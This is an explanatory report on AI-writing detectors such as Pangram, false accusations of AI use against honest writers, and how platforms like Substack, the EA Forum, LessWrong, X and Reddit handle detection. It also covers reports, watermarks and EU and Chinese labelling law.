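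Illingworth (2026), *Substack’s AI Detector and the Return of the Witch Hunt*, reports that Pangram rated his post complaining about the scan 100% AI, then 100% human after a free humanizer reworded it. He took this as proof that the scan is worth little. The result is good evidence that evasion is easy, but weak evidence that the scan wrongly flagged him, because he says he uses AI for editing and for an occasional turn of phrase, and Pangram judges the final wording.

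His claim that detectors are biased against people writing in a second language is based on the 2023 study of TOEFL essays, which did not include Pangram. SAN's *Substack’s new AI-detection tool has some critics worried about false flags* traces the concern about neurodivergent writers to a 2025 study of an old OpenAI detector. Neither study shows how Pangram treats a 120-word note by a writer from either group.

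A reader who takes a score of 54% to mean that AI wrote about half of a post would be misreading the number. Tech Trenches reports that Spero explained the scoring the day before the launch. Pangram 3.3 divided a text into segments of about 150 to 350 words and judged each as a whole, so a 200-word segment could count as AI even if a model had written only 50 of its words. For example, a model might write 150 words of a 600-word post that has three 200-word segments. If those words are spread evenly and Pangram flags all three segments, the reader sees 100%. If they all fall in one segment, the reader sees 33%. Spero called the behaviour "not ideal" and said that changes were coming.

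Many people welcomed the tool. Sam Kriss, a British freelance writer with a popular newsletter, told Weinreich that detection was imperfect but "good enough", and that platforms will survive only if they can guarantee human authorship. Sarah Fay, who teaches creative writing at Northwestern University, was surprised that so many writers felt caught out. She sees nothing wrong with using AI but wants writers to be open about it. In the comments under a Racket News article, one person said they had unsubscribed from several writers because the articles had begun to sound alike. Another, who believes in "correct spelling, punctuation, and proofreading", said that people had accused them of pasting in AI text when every word was their own.

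Best's case is strongest for long posts, where Pangram rarely flags human writing, and weaker for notes and comments just over the 100-word minimum. Keeping results private limits the harm but can't prevent it, because a reader can publish a screenshot.

### From a score to an accusation

Pangram's reputation for accuracy makes people more likely to act on its scores. The Atlantic's *America Has a Pangram Problem* reports that almost every recent high-profile accusation of passing off AI writing as human work began with the tool. A major publisher withdrew a horror novel days before its planned American release in March 2026, partly because of a Pangram result. Others used the tool to challenge the authorship of newspaper articles, prize-winning stories and parts of an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV.

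According to the article, a mostly reliable detector may be more dangerous than a broken one. Few people would believe a detector that labelled the US Constitution AI-written, as ZeroGPT did in 2023. But if a detector wrongly flags only one honest writer in 10,000, that writer has to persuade people who know it is hardly ever wrong.

An accusation of using AI can harm a writer before anyone has established whether it is true. Illingworth (2026), in *You Will Be Accused of Using AI*, recounts the case of Jerry Falade, a first-time crime novelist. Fourteen publishers competed for his book, and one reportedly offered more than $2 million for it and a second book. Then people who had read the manuscript began saying it looked like AI. Within days his agents withdrew the book because they could no longer establish how he had written it. Falade denies using AI and says nobody asked him anything.

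An accusation of using AI is easiest to disprove when the text is old. Zeale reported that in March 2026 the British author Adam Kay ran part of a book he had written nearly ten years earlier through an AI checker, which rated it 29.7% AI-generated. No chatbot can have written a book that old. Writers of new work rarely have such a clear defence. In *My op-ed was flagged as AI. It wasn’t*, Farr can offer mainly her word. *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026) describes other writers who could not tell what had triggered a positive result.

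Schools have a procedure for weighing a detector's score against other evidence. Turnitin, which sells schools a detector, warns teachers not to punish a student based on its result alone, according to NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025). A school district in Florida uses the score to start a conversation rather than to decide a grade. A Substack reader, by contrast, may know nothing about the writer except the score, and nobody reviews the reader's conclusion.

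A platform can also make the accusation itself. TikTok labelled some of Nikolai Savic's elaborate cooking videos AI-generated, although he says he edited them painstakingly by hand. Savic, who has five million followers on TikTok, said that the label badly hurt his reputation with fans and that nobody at TikTok seemed to care (Shibu, 2026, *Tired of AI Slop on Your LinkedIn Feed?*). Judging video is a different technical problem from judging text, but a public label has much the same effect on both. Every viewer sees the label, whereas a Substack reader has to ask for a scan.

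Even without a detector, people on Reddit accuse others of posting AI-written text. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* describes Jenny Campbell, who answered a question about mental health with three careful paragraphs, opening and closing with encouragement as she had learned to do when counselling people. Someone replied that AI had written it. Her profile shows her defending herself about a dozen times in five months, sometimes against comments that amounted to harassment. Her accusers seldom gave reasons. Campbell is deaf and struggled to communicate as a child, so she had worked hard to write well.

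In an experiment described by Tech Trenches, Haoran Chu and colleagues showed invented college applications to 644 people in the United States. When participants believed that AI had written an application, they rated the applicant lower on competence, sociability, morality and future success. They were also more likely to suspect international students of using AI. The participants did not use a detector, so the experiment does not measure how much a Pangram score would affect such judgements.

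Deliberate false accusations by rivals are harder to document, because an accuser can always claim to have been sincere. *So...how can you prove your work's not AI-generated?* raises the possibility that spiteful writers could ruin their enemies and that politicians could try to get unflattering books cancelled, but these are fears rather than reported cases. The accusations against Campbell and Falade show that such a campaign could do harm with little evidence.

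### Companies with an interest in suspicion

Some companies sell both an AI detector and a tool for evading detection. Undetectable AI, launched in 2023, estimates whether a text is AI-written and also rewrites text so that detectors will miss it. When its detector flags a text, even wrongly, the user has a reason to buy the rewriting tool. If 1,000 students check essays they wrote themselves, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% wrongly flags ten of them, and one with a rate of 10% flags 100. Undetectable AI has less reason to reduce false positives than a company that sells only detection.

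A conflict of interest doesn't prove that a company rigged its detector. When the journalist David Gewirtz tested Undetectable AI's detector in October 2025, it rated one human-written sample 60% likely to be AI, which is consistent with rigging. But it also rated three AI-written samples between 75% and 77% likely to be human, which a company trying to frighten customers would be unlikely to want, whereas inaccuracy explains both results.

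The arrangement is especially bad for honest writers. Someone who pays for a humanizer after a false alarm has a model rewrite prose they wrote themselves. The result is AI-assisted, so a different detector might correctly flag it, and the humanizer may also have changed a figure or a name.

Pangram built a humanizer to test its own detector rather than to sell, but it does stand to gain from public concern about AI writing. On 9 July 2026 it published an analysis of just over a million social media posts, and 12 days later Best cited its figure for LinkedIn when announcing Substack's scan. The same month, Pangram raised $9 million from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, according to CJR. This doesn't make its figures wrong, and independent tests support much of what Pangram says about accuracy, but readers should still know who produced a statistic. 404 Media set a good example in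 its report on the dispute by disclosing that Pangram had once bought an advertisement from it.

Platforms have mixed interests too. LinkedIn offered its members AI writing tools for three years before it gave them a button to report AI-written posts. Substack told new writers that those who post at least three notes in their launch week gain 50% more subscribers. The newsletter Tech Trenches argues that Substack rewarded frequent posting and then held individual writers responsible for the AI text that followed. The argument is plausible, but Tech Trenches concedes that it has no data linking Substack's advice to the use of AI.

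### Honest writers who change their style

Campbell eventually stopped using em dashes after reading that they are a sign of AI, and she began to put mistakes into her comments on purpose, which she finds "painful". Ida-Emilia Kaukonen, a Substack writer quoted by Tech Trenches, had also given up em dashes. On the morning of the launch, a detector she did not name rated her writing 79% AI. When she added text written by a model, the score fell to 54%. She said she was uncomfortable having to destroy her voice further to avoid looking like a machine.

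The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, says that some authors have reported changing their style so that they don't sound like AI. These accounts show that this happens, but not how often. People who have been accused of using AI are also more likely to tell a journalist about it than people who have never worried about sounding like AI.

To test whether accusations of using AI change how honest writers write, a study could follow people who demonstrably don't use it and compare their prose before and after an accusation. Counting em dashes across a whole network would not settle the question, because they could also become rarer if newer models used fewer or more people told chatbots to leave them out.

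Changing style may not protect a writer from accusations. Removing the dashes from a post is unlikely to change how Pangram classifies it, though it could help with human accusers, who often look for one or two familiar signs. But those signs change over time. Alex Reinhart of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues took 12,000 human texts, gave language models the first 500 words of each and had them write the next 500. ChatGPT used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human writers did. Reinhart told WHYY that some of the patterns his team found have shrunk or disappeared in newer versions, so a writer may be avoiding words that no longer suggest AI.

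Campbell's deliberate mistakes will make her comments worse. They may also bring her new accusations if some readers still take grammatical errors as a sign of AI, as many did in Jakesch and colleagues' experiments.

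## What can a platform do about evasion and misuse?

Many measures that help honest writers also help people who post AI slop. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer posts but misses more AI-written ones, and letting authors preview the detector's verdict helps both honest authors and evaders. A platform therefore has to decide which errors it can tolerate.

### Matching the penalty to the evidence

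The simplest way to protect honest writers is to flag fewer posts. Suppose AI wrote 100,000 of a million posts, and a hypothetical detector has two possible thresholds. The lower one catches 94% of the AI-written posts and wrongly flags 1% of the human-written ones, while the higher one catches 70% and wrongly flags 0.01%. Moving to the higher threshold wrongly flags 8,910 fewer human-written posts but misses 24,000 more AI-written ones.

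Whether that is a good trade depends on what the platform does to a flagged post. If acting on an AI-written post brings a benefit *B*, and acting on a human-written one does harm *H*, the platform should act only when the probability that AI wrote the post is above

*H* / (*H* + *B*).

If wrongly down-ranking a post does four times as much harm as correctly down-ranking one does good, a platform should down-rank a post only when the probability that it is AI-written is above 80%. If the ratio for removing posts is 99 to 1, the probability should be above 99% before the platform removes one. Nobody has measured these harms and benefits for a social network, and a platform may underestimate the harm because it falls mostly on authors.

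Down-ranking does less damage than removal, but authors may never find out about it. Penalties that the affected person can't detect are called shadow banning, which Leerssen, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, discusses in *An end to shadow banning?* A public label is easy to notice and leaves the decision to readers, but a wrong label can damage an author's reputation.

Some networks limit recommendations of AI-generated content or let users choose to see less of it. *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Snapchat decided to stop recommending wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed, and that Pinterest lets users reduce AI-generated content in their own feeds. With a setting like Pinterest's, an author whose post is wrongly flagged as AI-generated loses only readers who turned the filter on.

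A platform can also have a person check each flag before imposing a penalty, as Kagi does with reports. On a large network, reviewers could start with the posts that stand to lose the most readers. They would be more useful for judging whether a post lacks substance than whether AI wrote it, since most people are poor at recognizing AI writing. They should give their verdict before they see the detector's score, or they may simply agree with it.

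### The Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong

The Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a discussion site about the most effective ways of doing good, used to ask authors to disclose AI-written text. On 3 July 2026 it replaced that rule with automatic labels because self-disclosure had failed in two ways (EA Forum, 2026). Some authors added unnecessary disclosures when they had not used AI or had used it only for research. Others posted low-effort AI text with a statement that they had substantially edited and endorsed it.

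Pangram's detector now scores each new post, and the forum gives it one of four results: no label, "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators chose bands instead of exact scores so they would not have to rely on Pangram being completely accurate. They set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI writing get no label. Posts published before the new policy are exempt.

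Authors can check the label in advance by saving a draft and waiting a few seconds. If they disagree with it, they can email the moderators or report their own post with an explanation.

The moderators describe the policy as a "liberal" middle course. They rejected a ban because some writers find language models helpful and some readers don't mind the result. They also rejected leaving everything to readers' votes, because a post can look well made and waste a lot of a reader's time before they notice it contains hardly any ideas. The forum acts on quality separately. If someone has a model turn bullet points into a bad post and publishes it unedited, the moderators move it to the author's personal blog, where fewer people see it. If someone tries to build a reputation by having a model write thoughtful replies to popular posts, the moderators can ban them for spam.

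The moderators had already used Pangram internally to decide whether authors needed to disclose AI use, and they call it "remarkably accurate". They give no error rates, so this is weak evidence. However, Pangram does well in independent tests on text like long forum posts.

The preview is the policy's main weakness, because an evader can revise a draft until the label disappears. With only four bands, each attempt gives the evader at most two bits of information, far less than an exact score would, but an attempt takes only seconds. Anyone can already buy access to Pangram, so the preview gives evaders only a little extra help. The benefit to honest authors, who can see a wrong label before their readers do, probably outweighs that.

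One commenter objected that the policy uses the wrong criterion, because an author can repeat a model's faulty research in their own words and get no label, while someone who checks every claim and repeatedly revises a model's draft may get one. Another replied that voting can deal with bad research, but readers can't tell from a text whose words they are reading, and they have a right to know. A more accurate detector would not settle this disagreement, because the two commenters want different things from a label.

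LessWrong, a related forum about reasoning and AI, has a stricter rule. Authors must put AI-written text in marked blocks labeled with the model that produced it. Light editing by a model doesn't count as AI writing, but rewriting several sentences in a row does. The site's reasoning is that readers take a person's post as a statement of what that person believes, and a model's phrasing can commit an author to claims they would not defend.

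LessWrong's marked blocks show readers which passages a model wrote, whereas the EA Forum's labels describe only the post as a whole. The blocks work badly for text that a person and a model have revised together, because no passage is the work of just one of them. LessWrong also automatically rejects posts, including those by established members, if the text outside the blocks scores too high for AI writing. A false positive can therefore keep a post off LessWrong, while on the EA Forum it adds a label that the author can dispute.

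### Making reports harder to abuse

A platform can give more weight to people whose earlier reports turned out to be right. If reviewers have checked *n* of a member's reports and confirmed *c* of them, a simple estimate of that member's reliability is

(*c* + *k* × *m*) / (*n* + *k*),

where *m* is the average share of reports that reviewers confirm and *k* sets how slowly the estimate moves away from that average. With *m* = 30% and *k* = 10, a new member starts at 30%. Someone with 18 of 20 reports confirmed rises to 70%, and someone with none of 20 confirmed falls to 10%.

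Facebook has used a similar idea. Tessa Lyons, a product manager there, told the *Washington Post* in 2018 that the company had begun to rate how trustworthy users were when they reported news as false. People often reported stories because they disagreed with them or wanted to hurt a publisher. A platform can rate members this way only if reviewers have checked some of each member's reports. Attackers can also build a good record by reporting obvious spam, then falsely report an honest author. Starting new accounts with a rating near zero instead of the average would at least make attackers build that record first.

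Discounting linked accounts makes a coordinated attack much harder. In the earlier example, a post with 1,000 viewers needed 30 reports to lose reach, and 20 colluding accounts succeeded slightly more than half the time. If the platform counts those 20 accounts as one, they need 29 more reports from the other 980 viewers. At a report rate of 1%, the chance of getting them is about one in two million.

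Links between accounts are hard to find. Linked accounts may share a device, have been created on the same day or keep reporting the same people. Reporting the same posts can suggest a link, but members don't choose posts at random. If two members each picked ten posts at random from a million, they would share 0.0001 posts on average, so five shared posts would be very suspicious. Colleagues, however, read the same posts and use the same office network, and they may independently dislike the same empty post. Counting their reports as one would lose some genuine evidence.

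A third approach is to require agreement between people who usually disagree. X uses it for Community Notes, in which volunteers write notes under misleading posts and rate each other's notes. The core of X's published method predicts how user *u* will rate note *n* as

μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here μ is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generously the user tends to rate, and *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is regardless of viewpoint. The numbers *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the user and the note on a scale of opinion that the program derives from past ratings. If people on only one side like a note, the product *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ accounts for their ratings and *i*ₙ stays low. X shows the note only if *i*ₙ is high enough.

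The same idea would protect the hypothetical immigration post described earlier. Its opponents reported it on 6% of views and other readers on 1%, so the average was 3.5%, above the 3% cut-off. If the platform limited a post's reach only when both groups' report rates exceeded 3%, this post would keep its audience. An AI-written post that both groups reported on 5% of views would still lose reach.

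This method doesn't help if both groups make the same mistake, such as taking formal prose for AI writing. It also misses slop that only one group sees. On LinkedIn, the important division may be between salespeople and engineers rather than between political camps, and the program would have to learn this division from very little data. Community Notes collects favourable and unfavourable ratings, while LinkedIn's button collects only complaints. LinkedIn hasn't disclosed whether its safeguards include any of these three methods.

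Changing the report button would take less work. LinkedIn could offer a separate "show me less from this author" option for people who are merely annoyed.

### Behaviour and identity

An account's behaviour can reveal automation even when its wording doesn't. An account that posts 200 comments of 60 words in an hour produces 200 words a minute, far more than most people can type. A spammer can slow down to 20 comments an hour, but then needs ten times as many accounts to post as much. Disguising behaviour therefore usually costs more than disguising style, since rewording a comment with a language model costs almost nothing.

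Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* quotes Nikita Bier, X's head of product, as saying that the company had removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate replies. Most of them posted "thought-leadership slop" about AI to gain followers and attract paid promotion. The figure comes from X, which gave no estimate of how many removals were wrong.

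According to Bier, one spammer changed methods 40 times in six months, each time after X had blocked the previous one. He said X now responds to a new method in 12 to 18 hours, whereas the same problem once lasted for months. If X had responded that quickly every time, the spammer would still have been active for 20 to 30 days out of about 180. Some spammers used X's chatbot, Grok, to write replies. Social Media Today noted in February that X offers Grok to anyone writing a post while X is trying to remove automated accounts.

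Reddit also uses signals from the moment someone creates an account. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* reports Reddit's claims that it blocks 23 million views of spam a day, catches about 25,000 posts and comments and cancels almost two million inauthentic votes. If the first two figures describe the same posts and comments, they imply that each would otherwise have had about 920 views on average. Nobody outside the company can check that estimate, because the views never happened.

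Reddit also says that users saw 20% less spam in the first quarter of 2026. Engadget compares that quarter with the previous three months, while The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), a Bloomberg report, compares it with the same quarter a year earlier. Reddit says it caught more spam because its tools improved, not because spam increased.

Much of this spam is stealth marketing, which companies post in the hope that chatbots will repeat it as genuine opinion. Shanzila Ahmed, whose startup sells this service, told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some posts within a day and that Reddit had since removed some of them. She keeps posting so that new material replaces whatever Reddit takes down. Removing a post after a few days may therefore be too late to stop chatbots from citing it.

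Volunteer moderators made more than 52% of Reddit's removals in the second half of 2025. Relying on volunteers works less well in forums that marketers moderate, and Ahmed said some of her customers had become moderators by creating forums on their own subjects.

Privacy settings can make abuse harder to spot. PPC Land reports that Reddit let users hide their posting history, and that moderators then saw bot farms use the option to avoid detection. Reddit has since introduced an "App" label for permitted automated accounts and requires suspicious accounts to prove that a person runs them.

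Identity checks make each extra account harder to create, which helps against both spam and coordinated reports. However, the platform has to actually verify who people are. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy its "verified" badge without X properly checking their identity. Checks also put off people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as someone writing about an illness or an employer.

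These behavioural signals are good evidence against bot farms but poor evidence of whether an ordinary member used AI, because none of them identifies the author of a particular text. A verified member who pastes in one ChatGPT post a week behaves like any other member, and an honest company may schedule all its posts with software.

### Watermarks and disclosure

A watermark doesn't depend on writing style, so it is unlikely to wrongly flag people who write their own posts in a formal style. By December 2026 Anthropic had added watermarks to the text of all the Claude models it lists, including older ones. In several older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer, including one who runs a commenting bot, changes settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are.

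A watermark shows only that AI was involved in producing a text, which a person may still have written. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that communications staff who use Claude to clean up, translate or format a press release could leave an AI signature on human work. This is much more likely with translation than with light proofreading. UNU's *Provenance, Not Proof* makes the general point in its title. A platform that down-ranked every watermarked post would penalise people who use Claude to translate their posts into a second language.

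Watermark detectors may become easier for platforms to use in 2027. Many providers have signed the EU's code of practice on marking, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that they must make their detectors work together by 2 February. They could share one detector or put a readable signpost in the content that shows which detector to use. A platform would then not have to run every provider's detector. But providers may still restrict text detectors to approved experts, and watermarks would remain weak on short comments.

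Platforms can let authors disclose AI use themselves, which requires no detector. X planned in February to let users tag their own AI-generated posts. But tagging puts honest authors at a disadvantage. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know it is AI-generated. Tags can also make untagged posts look more trustworthy than they are. If AI wrote 30% of posts and 40% of those were tagged, AI would still have written about one in five untagged posts.

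The wording of a label also matters. Freshfields reports that in tests in several EU countries, people noticed and understood icons better when they included a word such as "modified". This supports a moderator on the EA Forum who, when some commenters asked for a colour code instead of text at the top of posts, replied that newcomers would not know what the colours meant.

### Appeals

An appeal lets a platform correct a wrong flag using evidence the detector didn't have, such as drafts, notes or a document's editing history. Running the same detector again will usually repeat the error. Search Engine Journal describes one X user who received a notice that his account was spam, asked for a review and got it back about 12 hours later. Substack and Kagi also let people dispute results.

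Appeals can't make up for a high false positive rate, because many authors won't use them. If a detector wrongly flags 9,000 posts and authors appeal a tenth of them, 8,100 remain wrongly flagged even if reviewers decide every appeal correctly. Authors who don't know about a penalty can't appeal it.

### EU law on down-ranking

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to online platforms in general since February 2024, addresses hidden penalties. Under Article 17, a hosting service that restricts a post's visibility because the post is illegal or breaks the service's terms must give the author a clear and specific statement of reasons. The act's recitals list demotion in rankings as one such restriction. The service must also disclose in the statement whether it used automated means. Deceptive, high-volume commercial spam is exempt from these requirements.

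Article 20, which appears in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, gives authors at least six months to complain about such a decision, electronically and free of charge. The platform must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, not by automated means alone. The smallest companies are exempt from this article.

A Dutch case shows that these rights can matter. X had made the account of Danny Mekić, a researcher, hard to find in searches. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled in his favour, finding that X had not explained the restriction properly.

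It is less clear whether the same duties apply to slop. They cover posts that are illegal or break a platform's terms, and LinkedIn has said that its button is not a way to report policy violations. LinkedIn could argue that it recommends some posts less than others, as every feed does. Authors could reply that a classifier built to keep certain posts away from strangers restricts those posts' visibility. If LinkedIn's argument succeeded, LinkedIn would still have to describe the main criteria of its recommendation system in its terms, but it would not owe each author an explanation. Its notice in Post Analytics is not a full statement of reasons, because it omits what was wrong with the post.

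Very large platforms, including LinkedIn, have further duties. The text of the act published by the Council of the EU requires them to assess risks to freedom of expression and other rights at least once a year, and before they introduce features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must consider how people could manipulate the service through inauthentic or automated use, which would cover coordinated reports. They must also pay for an independent audit every year. The act's list of possible remedies includes prominent marks on deceptive AI-generated images, audio and video, but not on text.

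### Marking duties in the EU and China

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires the companies that provide AI generators to mark their output as AI-generated. The transition period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The exemption for systems that only help with standard editing probably covers LinkedIn's new proofreading tool.

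People who publish AI-generated text have a narrower duty. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, they must label text that informs the public on matters of public interest, such as politics or health. Private use is exempt, but someone who regularly earns money from the activity counts as a professional. A consultant who posts AI-written health advice to win clients might have to label it. No label is required if a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed the substance of the text, not just its spelling, and someone takes editorial responsibility. Most posts about leadership or productivity probably fall outside the rule. Article 50 also doesn't require a social network to search for AI-written posts.

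China gives platforms a larger role. Its labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require generators to add visible labels and hidden marks in a file's metadata, and require users to declare AI-generated content when they post it. Platforms must check posts and add a public notice with one of three levels of certainty. They must label content as AI-generated if the metadata identifies it as such, as possibly AI-generated if only the user has declared it, and as suspected AI-generated if there is neither a mark nor a declaration but they find other traces of AI.

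The three levels represent the evidence more accurately than a single label would, because they distinguish between different kinds of evidence. But text pasted into a post carries no metadata, so the platform has to rely on the author's declaration or on its own detector. If the detector wrongly flags an honest Chinese writer, the post can therefore get a public notice of suspicion, whereas LinkedIn would only have shown it to fewer people.
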